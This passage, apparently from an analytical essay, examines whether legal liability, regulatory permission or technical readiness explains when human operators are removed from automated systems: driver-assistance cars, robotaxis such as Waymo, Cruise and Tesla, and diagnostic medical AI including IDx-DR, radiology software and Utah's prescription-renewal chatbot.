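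Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit is pending. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury put most of the blame on the driver. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news site 快科技 (2026). Tesla would still owe about $170 million after that cut.

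Tesla has settled other cases before trial. In September 2026 it settled a suit over a Model S on Autopilot that hit a parked fire truck in California in 2023, killing the driver (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). The judge had already called the name Autopilot misleading and let the plaintiffs pursue a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation, according to another Chinese site, IT之家 (2026). The terms are secret, so the settlement is little evidence of how much a supervising driver reduces what the carmaker pays.

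*Benavides* shows that having a driver supervise may not protect the maker from very large damages. If the verdict survives, Level 2 will offer makers less protection, and the extra liability at Level 3 will look smaller by comparison. Makers would then have less reason to keep the driver watching. They might also remove features, as the Chamber predicts, or monitor drivers more closely. We can't judge which response will be common from one verdict with unusually high punitive damages, and in minor crashes the driver's insurer probably still pays.

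A Florida Senate bill would have limited manufacturers' liability for advanced driver-assistance systems, but it stalled in committee in March 2026.

### Laws that assign the risk in advance

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to let the driver of a Level 3 car look away from the road. The driver must stay alert enough to take over when the car signals them to, or when it is obvious that the system can no longer handle the driving.

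The German rules on compensation changed less. Bergmann's slides list four parts: the driver is liable for negligence, the owner is strictly liable, the maker is liable for defects, and insurance compensates the victim. The owner's strict liability applies whether a person or the software was driving. A victim can therefore claim from the owner's insurer as before, and an insurer that can prove a defect can try to recover the money from the maker. The 2017 reform also doubled the cap on strict liability for deaths and injuries in automated driving, to €10 million per accident.

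A German carmaker doesn't automatically pay for a Level 3 crash. How much it pays depends on how often insurers pursue it and win, which may not be often for small claims. Level 3 probably shifted less liability to carmakers in Germany than the publicity about Mercedes's promise suggested. A second law, in 2021, allowed Level 4 vehicles in approved areas, overseen by a technical supervisor who can work remotely.

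British law treats criminal liability separately from compensation. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, for example for speeding or dangerous driving. The immunity ends if the user fails to respond in time to a request to take over, and it does not cover matters such as insurance or seat belts. Each authorised car must have a company responsible for keeping it up to standard, and regulators can fine that company for failures.

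The immunity covers only criminal responsibility. Under an earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer compensates the victim first and may then claim against whoever was responsible, including the maker. As in Germany, the maker's final share depends partly on what the insurer can prove.

China may go further with a draft traffic law, first considered by the national legislature in August 2026, that would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations while the autonomous function is active. A manufacturer or importer that blames something else would have to supply the evidence, according to Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* (2026). Yicai Global's *China Revises Its Road Traffic Safety Law to Include Self-Driving* (2026) describes the rule as covering accidents too. But Zheng Fei, a law professor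 who advised on the draft, told Sixth Tone that it does not fully address compensation, product liability or the moments when control passes between car and driver. The driver could still be blamed if the system switches itself off just before a crash.

### Whether cars followed the law

If unclear liability had been the main obstacle, Level 3 cars should have appeared soon after the law became clear.

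| Place | Legal change | Level 3 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Driver may look away from 2017; UN approval rule from 2021 | Mercedes from 2022, BMW from 2024; both withdrawing in 2026 |
| California and Nevada | State approvals in 2023 | Mercedes from late 2023; withdrawn in 2026 |
| Britain | Insurer pays first under 2018 Act; user's immunity under 2024 Act | None on sale |
| China | Draft law of August 2026 | Trials from December 2025 |

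In Germany, the introduction of Level 3 cars followed approval rules more closely than liability law. Audi presented a Level 3 system for its A8 in 2017, the year of the reform, but no international approval rule existed yet, and Audi dropped the system in 2020 without ever activating it for customers. Mercedes won approval for its system within a year of the UN rule taking effect.

Evidence from California and Nevada supports the same conclusion. Mercedes began selling Drive Pilot there after the states approved it, without a new statute on who would be liable. Britain doesn't yet provide a test, because its law divides liability clearly but makers have had no way to get a car authorised. In 2025 the government expected the full authorisation scheme to be working only in the second half of 2027.

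China's trials began before the draft law. Changan, a state-owned carmaker, put 46 Level 3 cars on Chongqing's roads in December 2025, according to Caixin's *Changan Auto Deploys Level 3 Self-Driving Fleet on Public Roads* (2025). Under the pilot rules, according to iChongqing, the driver pays first for an accident that is the car's fault and may then claim from the maker if a defect caused it. This favours makers and may have encouraged them to take part. But TechInsights (2026) describes the trials as low-speed validation exercises that government policy made possible, not commercial launches.

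Cui Dongshu, who heads the China Passenger Car Association, told Yicai Global that clear legal liability is a precondition for selling Level 3 and Level 4 cars on a large scale. China published its first mandatory safety standard for such cars at about the same time as the draft law, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). Sales may well rise after the law passes, but it will be hard to tell whether the law or the standard caused the increase.

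According to *From 'hands-free' to 'eyes-off'* (St. John and Householder, 2026), as of October 2026 no passenger car in production let its driver look away from the road. Several carmakers aim to offer one that does in 2028. General Motors plans to start with highway driving in the Cadillac Escalade IQ, an expensive electric SUV, and then extend the system to its pickups and other large SUVs. The company is using simulators to measure how quickly drivers absorbed in the phone game Candy Crush can take back control.

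Some car executives still doubt eyes-off driving because of safety, liability and weak demand, according to Claims Journal's *GM Targets 'Eyes-Off' Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026). But the analyst Sam Abuelsamid told St. John and Householder that buyers will be more willing to pay once the car frees up their time. A highway system would free up time far more often than one that worked only in slow traffic.

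GM announced its plan without any new federal law to limit what it would owe after a crash. If it goes ahead without such a law, better technology and paying customers will have outweighed the added liability. Carmakers also have to seek approval state by state, and Abuelsamid said it remains to be seen where GM will be able to offer the system.

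## Robotaxis: removing the safety driver

A robotaxi company usually controls the cars and pays the people who monitor them. While the company tests its software on public roads, a safety driver sits behind the wheel, watches the traffic and takes over when the software makes a mistake.

The safety driver does much the same job as the owner of a Level 2 car but protects the company from liability far less. The company is vicariously liable when an employee carelessly misses a hazard, and few safety drivers could pay the damages for a death themselves. The victim can also argue that the company trained or supervised the driver badly. As with pilots and train drivers, liability should therefore have little effect on when companies remove the safety driver.

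### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. Uber had put two people in each test car until the previous autumn.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

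| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | It switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discards its record of her movement each time |
| 1.2 | It recognises that a collision is imminent but holds back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the car begins to slow |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

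The car was still going 39 mph when it hit Herzberg. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. They had also set Volvo's automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever their system was driving, so that the two would not interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed below 10 mph in the other three.

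Uber had in effect left emergency braking to Vasquez, who spent about a third of the trip looking down. Police found that a television show had been streaming on her phone, though her lawyers said she was only listening to it. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak driver supervision among the contributing factors.

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms. A year later, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Vasquez may have served as a moral crumple zone in the criminal case, but having a safety driver in the car did not spare Uber from paying the family.

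Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, and the company sold its self-driving unit in 2020. *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) attributes the retreat to the crash and to a lawsuit over trade secrets. Uber returned to the business with partners, and driverless tests began around San Francisco in November 2026.

### Waymo's path to driverless service

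Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began as a Google project in 2009. It started testing cars with nobody behind the wheel near Phoenix, Arizona, in 2017, and opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020.

That month Waymo published an analysis of 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all with a safety driver. Whenever a driver had taken over, engineers simulated what the car would have done alone. The cars had been in 18 real collisions, and the simulations added 29 that the drivers had probably prevented. Testing with safety drivers therefore let Waymo estimate *p0*, the accident risk without an operator, before removing them.

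Waymo has since grown quickly. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities with public service in September 2026. The company had about 4,000 cars in October and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026).

The best evidence that the cars were ready comes from two comparisons with human drivers. Waymo's own researchers studied 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025. They compared all Waymo crashes, whoever caused them, with police-reported human crashes on ordinary streets in the same areas, adjusted for unreported injury crashes. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. In September 2025, after 127 million miles, the company put the reduction in serious crashes at about 90%.

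In the other study, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million of Waymo's miles with a human baseline drawn from more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles of driving.

| Claims over 25.3 million miles | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 26 | 2 | 92% |

Waymo took part in both studies, but small choices of method can't explain differences this large. The studies compare Waymo cars with ordinary drivers, though, and a Waymo car with an attentive safety driver might do better than one without. The data also can't show much about deaths. American drivers are involved in roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so at that rate even 200 million miles would produce only about two.

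More recent collision figures from California have no human benchmark, because the state counts any contact, however minor, and nobody collects such complete data on human drivers. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 201 collisions in 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in seven quarters.

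The claims data also allow a rough comparison of liability costs with wages. Suppose a robotaxi works 16 hours a day and covers 60,000 miles a year. Safety drivers at $25 an hour would cost about $146,000 a year. At the claim rate for human drivers, the car would generate about 0.19 property claims and 0.06 injury claims a year. If these cost $5,000 and $50,000 each, claims would total about $4,000 a year. Wages would be about 36 times that amount, so routine claims are unlikely to give a company reason to keep the driver. A rare, very large verdict might, but the company would probably have to pay that with a driver aboard too.

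Waymo's cars are more ready for some driving conditions than others. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. According to Popa's *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called Waymo's driverless cars an imminent hazard and barred them from all California freeways on 11 November. Waymo had already stopped freeway rides in May after similar incidents and recalled the software of 3,871 vehicles.

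Waymo said that the construction-zone incident caused no collision or injury, so it probably owed nothing. It still paused freeway rides in its other markets, where California's order did not apply. Waymo may have doubted that its cars were ready, or feared that a crash would lead to damages and a loss of public trust.

### How Cruise lost its permit

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. In August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates taxi-like services, allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at all hours.

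On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented what happened. The DMV said Cruise had not shown officials the part of the video with the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide.

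The human driver fled, and Cruise settled with the pedestrian for a reported $8 million to $12 million. The settlement fits Marchant and Bazzi's expectation that victims will pursue the company behind an automated car even when someone else started the accident. But the payment was only about a thousandth of the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise.

Cruise returned to a few cities in 2024 with safety drivers. That December, General Motors stopped funding the service, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand it. The suspension had already stopped Cruise's driverless rides in California, but the company's service ended because of this investment decision, while the rules on who pays for a crash stayed the same.

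### Tesla in Texas and California

Tesla is a better test because it used similar cars and software in two states but removed the operator in only one. It launched a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor. A month later it began offering rides around San Francisco, with an employee in the driver's seat.

On 22 January 2026 Tesla started giving rides in Austin without safety monitors, at first in only "a few" cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). By August the whole Austin fleet appeared to run without them, according to Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026). In September Tesla added the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla then had 420 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas,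 45 of them Cybercabs, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*.

#### Permits

When Tesla first removed monitors from its robotaxis, Texas required very little of the company. A 2017 statute allowed cars with no human driver if they were insured, could obey traffic law and recorded data. A newer law, which the state began enforcing in May 2026, requires companies to get state authorisation, but they mostly certify their own compliance.

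California requires much more. The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment, and a company also needs the CPUC's permission to carry paying passengers. Before a company tests without a driver, the DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires it to submit a structured argument that its system is safe, prove that it can pay $5 million in damages, and complete a minimum number of supervised miles, which is 250,000 for heavy trucks.

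Tesla was among 31 companies with a permit to test with a safety driver, according to Movemnt's *Autonomous vehicles logged 4 million test miles on California roads in 2024*. But it had reported only 562 miles of these tests to the state by 2024, and none since 2019. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists several kinds of permit for Waymo and none for Tesla.

Tesla can still charge for rides around San Francisco because it runs them under an ordinary charter permit, like a limousine company. Legally, the employee drives the car and the software only assists. The DMV's rules bar companies from charging the public for rides in autonomous test cars, so keeping a person at the wheel lets Tesla earn fares without a driverless permit.

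New York makes a similar distinction. In September 2026, the city's transportation department said Tesla did not need an autonomous-vehicle permit for the Cybercabs it was testing there, because they had steering wheels and a person in the driver's seat (Khalifeh, *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?*, 2026).

Tesla can't remove its drivers in California today because it lacks permission, but that is partly its own doing. It could have reported supervised miles and applied for the permits, as Waymo did. It may have thought its system would not pass, or not wanted to publish its test results.

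#### Injury law

Texas and California both make employers pay for harm caused by a careless employee. They differ more on product liability, which matters more once the safety driver is gone. In Texas, a victim who blames a product's design must normally prove that a safer alternative was available, and the state caps punitive damages. California has no such cap, and a victim can sometimes win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

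Being sued over a driverless car is therefore probably cheaper in Texas, and Tesla removed its monitors there first, as we would expect if liability decided the timing. But California's stricter law has not stopped Waymo, which had the permits, from running thousands of driverless cars there.

#### Crash record

Tesla's crash record gives much weaker evidence of readiness than Waymo's. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counted the crashes that Tesla had reported to federal regulators by the end of September and found 19 with a monitor aboard and 24 without. The driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles, so they crashed about 12 times per million miles, twice as often as Waymo's cars in California. The difference may be larger, because California counts even trivial contacts. The Cybercab had eight crashes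 in its first two months, according to Loynds's *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (2026).

These figures don't show that removing the monitors made the cars more dangerous. For the fleet with monitors, Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin* reports at least eight crashes by January and 250,000 miles by early November. That is roughly 32 crashes per million miles, though the periods don't match exactly and Tesla has updated its software since. We also can't compare the two states directly, because Tesla's Californian cars count as driver assistance and their crashes don't appear among its robotaxi reports.

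### Where the oversight went

Tesla at first kept watching its robotaxis after removing the safety monitors from them. Electrek reported on video of the first unsupervised cars in Austin being followed by black Teslas with safety monitors inside. A monitor in a chase car can't reach the robotaxi's brake, so this arrangement probably prevented fewer accidents and cost more than keeping a monitor aboard. But it let Tesla advertise rides without a monitor.

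When a Waymo car meets something it can't handle, it stops and sends a request for advice to a remote assistant in an operations centre. Hubbard reports 161,824 such stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, about one every 200 miles. In February Waymo told a US senator that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. That is more than 40 cars per assistant, so the cost of assistance per car is small.

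Tesla also uses remote drivers, who steer, brake and accelerate the car. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote driver was in control, three of them since January 2026. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. In July, Tesla formally classified one of its crashes as a remote-operator collision, according to Walford's *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* (2026). None of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Amazon's Zoox describes a person driving remotely.

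California's rules distinguish remote drivers, who do some of the driving in real time, from remote assistants, who give the car information, advice or a new goal. Koopman thinks companies can use this distinction to avoid responsibility. He imagines a tram driver who wrongly accelerates through a red light and is clearly to blame. The company then moves the driver to an office, replaces the pedals with "stop" and "go" buttons, and sets up the software so that it requests input only when it cannot identify the light's colour. It also renames the driver an assistant and says that the software makes every driving decision. If the assistant wrongly presses "go" at a red light, the company can now say that no person was driving, even though the assistant's mistake sent the tram through the light.

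In January 2024, a Waymo car ran a red light after a remote operator gave it a wrong command. A moped rider lost control and fell, apparently in reaction to the car, but the two did not touch and nobody reported an injury.

If a court accepts that an assistant has no duty to other road users, the victim can bring only a product liability case, which Koopman considers much harder to win. He wants a driver's duty of care to extend to anyone whose advice is likely to change how the car moves.

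Koopman does not offer his essay as legal analysis. A court might well ignore the job title, since people can owe others reasonable care without being drivers, and employers are liable for the carelessness of office staff too.

Criminal responsibility is harder to assign when nobody is in the car. Under California's rules, police can send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Texas treats the owner of the driving system as the operator for traffic offences. Neither rule identifies a person to prosecute for a death like Herzberg's.

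### Liability, permission and readiness

The companies bore most of the cost of accidents with and without an operator, so their liability changed much less than permission and readiness did:

| Company and place | Operator in the car | Permission for driverless rides | Evidence of readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Phoenix, 2020 | Removed | Few requirements | Millions of supervised miles and simulations |
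| Waymo, San Francisco, 2023 | Removed for paid rides | Granted | Driverless record in two cities |
| Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023 | Driverless service stopped | Suspended | A serious failure after a collision |
| Tesla, Austin, 2026 | Removed | Few requirements | Limited, with frequent crashes |
| Tesla, San Francisco area, 2026 | Kept | None held | No separate crash data |

Legal permission best explains where companies removed their operators. It accounts for the difference between Tesla's two services and for the sudden end of Cruise's. Technical readiness explains more of Waymo's timing, since the company spent years testing near Phoenix although Arizona would have let it remove its drivers sooner. Readiness explains Tesla's timing less well, because Tesla removed its monitors with far less evidence than Waymo had. Wages, competition and Elon Musk's repeated public promises probably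 encouraged Tesla to act early, and Texas did not require it to wait.

Liability may still have influenced Tesla's choice of Texas. Nevada offers a way to separate the two explanations because it allows driverless taxis, but its cap on punitive damages excludes makers of defective products. In August 2026 the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) authorised Tesla to run up to 5,000 driverless cars around Las Vegas in the first year of its permit, and Waymo up to 1,000. If Tesla runs them without employees aboard, it will have accepted more liability than in Texas once it had permission. If it keeps employees in the cars, even though the same software drives without them in Austin, the liability explanation will look stronger.

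## Diagnostic software: who answers for a reading without a doctor

Many American radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, work for independent practices and carry their own malpractice insurance. If one of them misses a tumour, that insurer usually pays at least part of the damages. Doctors are legally accountable for malpractice whether or not they used AI, according to AJMC (2026). A hospital that let software read scans alone would lose the contribution from the radiologist's insurer. The break-even model therefore predicts that liability matters more here than in aviation or mining, and that doctors will stay until a maker or an insurer agrees to pay for the software's mistakes.

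### Software that assists and software that decides

The American exemption for software whose output a professional can review does not cover programs that analyse medical images. Their makers need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) whether or not a doctor checks the reading, but they need much stronger evidence if no doctor does.

In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa describes two routes to FDA approval. With an assistive program, a licensed doctor still reads the scan and signs the report, and the maker only has to show that the program performs as well as those already on sale. The maker of an autonomous program must also prove that it will reject scans that are blurry, come from an unfamiliar scanner or otherwise fall outside its competence. The FDA asks for more because a hidden software fault could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. Assistive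 programs therefore cost less to get approved, whoever is liable.

### The first program to diagnose alone

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, but treatment works well if doctors find the damage early. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the eye examinations that guidelines recommend. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, lets the staff of a family doctor's office screen for this damage. They photograph both retinas, and within seconds the program recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in a year.

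Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites in 2017. The staff who took the photographs had no experience of imaging eyes and received four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes, and readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them without knowing the program's answers. The researchers could compare both results for 819 people:

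| Experts' grading | Program found disease | Program found none |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease (198 people) | 173 | 25 |
| Mild disease or none (621 people) | 65 | 556 |

The program's sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease it found, was 87%. Its specificity, the share of patients without the disease it correctly cleared, was 91% after a correction for the extra high-risk patients the researchers had recruited. The targets agreed with the FDA were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The program also found all 16 patients with the most advanced form of the disease.

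In earlier studies, eye specialists who examined eyes with a lens and a light found only 33% to 73% of cases by the same grading standard. The program was therefore probably ready for this narrow task, though those specialists examined different patients. The program's maker paid for the trial, and the company's founder, Michael Abràmoff, was the lead author. But an outside firm locked the program beforehand and denied the company access to it until the trial ended. Even if the program had been wrong about all 40 people whose expert grading was missing, its sensitivity would have been 81%.

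In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. It is authorised only for people aged 22 or over who have diabetes and have not been diagnosed with retinopathy. It does not test for other eye diseases, and in the trial it did not flag six people with a possible sign of glaucoma.

#### The maker's promise to pay

The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, carries product liability insurance and indemnifies clinics. According to Mousa, it reimburses a clinic for damages caused by a misreading if the clinic followed the FDA's conditions. A clinic that tests a patient with known retinopathy, for example, would bear the loss itself.

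Abràmoff thinks every maker of such software should assume medical liability for it. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, which he wrote with Tobey and Char, defines autonomous AI as AI that makes clinical decisions without human oversight and whose creator assumes the medical liability. In a later study with co-authors from Stanford and Harvard, he presents liability as a way to give more patients access to good AI, according to Digital Diagnostics (2023).

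There is a good case for holding the maker liable. A family doctor who can't grade a retina can't check the program's answer, and is unlikely to buy a program whose mistakes the practice would have to pay for. The maker is also better placed to prevent further errors, because it can find and correct the fault. But Abràmoff is the company's executive chairman, and requiring every maker to accept liability would favour a company that already has insurance over smaller competitors.

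The promise is probably affordable because this disease develops slowly. A patient whom the program wrongly clears should be tested again within a year, and the program is least likely to miss the most dangerous cases. A missed lung cancer would cost far more than a missed case of this disease.

*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls the manufacturer's acceptance of liability innovative but exceptional. It also cites the manufacturer's report that over 1,000 clinics have the system, which is probably a small share of American primary care offices eight years after authorisation. The indemnity may have been necessary to sell the system, but it did not make adoption quick. Payment was another obstacle, since Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, set a national rate for such tests only in 2022.

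LumineticsCore is only moderate evidence that liability decides when operators are removed. The maker took on the liability, and clinics then used the program without a specialist, as the claim predicts. But the company had also proved that the program worked and had obtained regulatory permission. The program replaced few doctors, because many of the patients it screened would otherwise have had no eye examination.

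### Why radiologists still read scans

Radiology looked easier to automate. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. By the time Mousa wrote, the FDA had cleared over 700 radiology programs, but American hospitals were short of radiologists. Training programs offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and radiologists' average income had risen to $520,000, about 48% more than in 2015. Mousa gives three explanations for the continued demand, and liability is only part of one.

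First, programs perform worse in hospitals than in tests. Their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that did not supply the training data. Of the programs from 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested at only one. Most programs look for a single condition in a single type of image, and the training images tend to be clear, with an undisputed diagnosis. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

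Early tests of diagnostic software can be misleading, as they were for an older generation of programs that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The FDA approved these programs in 1998, and by 2010 doctors used them for about 74% of American mammograms. Trials had suggested that they helped, but in ordinary clinics, doctors who used them ordered 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. Doctors also relied on the marks too much. In a 2004 experiment, specialists found 68% of cancers without the software but only about half with it, largely because they took an unmarked image to be clear.

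Mousa's second explanation is legal and involves both regulatory approval and liability. Few programs have met the FDA's standard for working alone, and malpractice insurers are reluctant to cover those that have. Many policies now contain wording such as "Coverage applies solely to interpretations reviewed and authenticated by a licensed physician", and the insurer Berkley offers an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Insurers worry that one faulty program could injure many patients at once, and diagnostic errors already account for about a third of malpractice payouts.

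The third explanation is that reading scans is only part of the job, and that cheaper scans lead doctors to order more. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising examinations, teaching and advising other doctors. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists worked faster, but the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and hospitals needed just as many radiologists. One of Mousa's readers objected that many radiologists now work from home and have almost no contact with patients, so the 36% may be out of date. But this explanation would apply even if software were perfect and fully insured.

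All three explanations predict that radiologists will keep their jobs, so we can't tell from rising employment which is right. Only the first two also explain why a doctor still signs each report. Under the third, a hospital could let software sign the simple reports and give its radiologists other work.

#### How much the insurance exclusions matter

Insurers outside the United States have adopted similar exclusions. Medical Protection, a British-based organisation that defends doctors against claims, helps members who use AI only if a clinician keeps oversight and makes the final decision (*New policy*, 2025). It also excludes claims about defects in the software. A doctor who let a program decide alone would therefore have no protection against claims over the decision or over software defects, unless the maker provided it.

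Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan report that other insurers are restoring cover under specific conditions or selling separate AI policies. Some malpractice insurers now offer additional AI cover, according to Medical Economics' *AI on Trial* (2025).

At ordinary insurance prices, liability would not save a radiologist's job. If a radiologist earns $520,000, spends 36% of the time reading 15,000 scans a year, and pays $30,000 for malpractice insurance, each reading costs about $12 in salary and $2 in insurance. A hospital that used free software for the readings and took over the whole insurance cost would save money unless claims became more than six times as expensive. A single software fault that affected thousands of patients could raise claims that much, so an insurer might refuse cover instead of raising the price.

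Insurance exclusions should matter most to small practices that can't survive a large claim. Many large American hospital systems insure themselves, so exclusions in commercial policies don't explain why they keep radiologists. In Britain, the state indemnifies the health service. NHS Resolution, which handles the service's negligence claims, confirms that this indemnity covers care involving AI and expects patients to sue the hospital far more often than the developer. Removing the human reader changes the hospital's liability little, but NHS Resolution still tells clinicians to check an AI result before they act on it.

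The head of New York City's public hospitals, Mitchell Katz, said in 2026 that AI could already replace many radiologists if regulators allowed it. Radiologists objected that this would endanger patients. Katz's hospitals already pay for most of their doctors' mistakes, so we would expect him to blame regulation rather than liability. His critics cite both liability and readiness. In a debate that the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reported in February 2026, the radiologist Hong argued that generative AI can't take legal responsibility for a reading. She also said that it misses some rare and subtle findings and invents others, which would be a reason to keep the doctor even if someone else agreed to pay for its mistakes.

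### The Swedish mammography trial

Much better evidence on readiness came in January 2026 from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reported a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. In one group, a program estimated the risk in each image and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the low-risk images, and two read the high-risk ones.

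Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that radiologists' reading work fell by 44%.

The Swedish trial is strong evidence that most mammograms don't need a second reader. At least one radiologist read every image, so the trial can't show whether mammograms need a radiologist at all. American clinics usually have only one reader, so the result gives them little reason to remove anyone.

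### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has come closer to removing the doctor, though from a different task. The company Doctronic runs a chatbot that renews existing prescriptions. A patient proves their identity and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. The program then either sends a renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. It covers about 190 common medicines, but no controlled drugs, and it is not allowed to start a treatment or change a dose.

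State law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, the state will not enforce that rule against Doctronic for 12 months. Doctors are to withdraw in three stages:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks each decision before the pharmacy receives it.
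- For the next 1,000, a doctor checks each decision afterwards.
- After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

#### Who pays in Utah

The agreement relaxes the rules on what Doctronic may do, but not its liability. Patients keep every legal remedy they had, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the state agencies involved. Doctronic says that a malpractice policy covers its AI and holds it to the same legal standards as a doctor (Nolan, 2026, *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*). The state doesn't seem to have required the policy. The agreement calls for adequate financial resources but does not list insurance among the company's obligations. The company's statement does not include the policy's limits or exclusions, which matter a great deal.

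The agreement also covers cases where a doctor is the "named prescriber" on a renewal without ever dealing with the patient. Utah promises not to discipline a doctor for this, but the promise doesn't bind patients, who could still sue. The doctor could then become a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it.

Stanford law professor Michelle Mello explained in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't decided whether Doctronic has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* has since listed changes to the company's terms "to clarify liability" among the pilot's improvements.

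#### Why doctors were still checking

The service opened in January 2026. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend it, arguing that each renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement and that nobody had consulted the board. The state refused the next day. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) said that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that the program would have to show good results before this changed.

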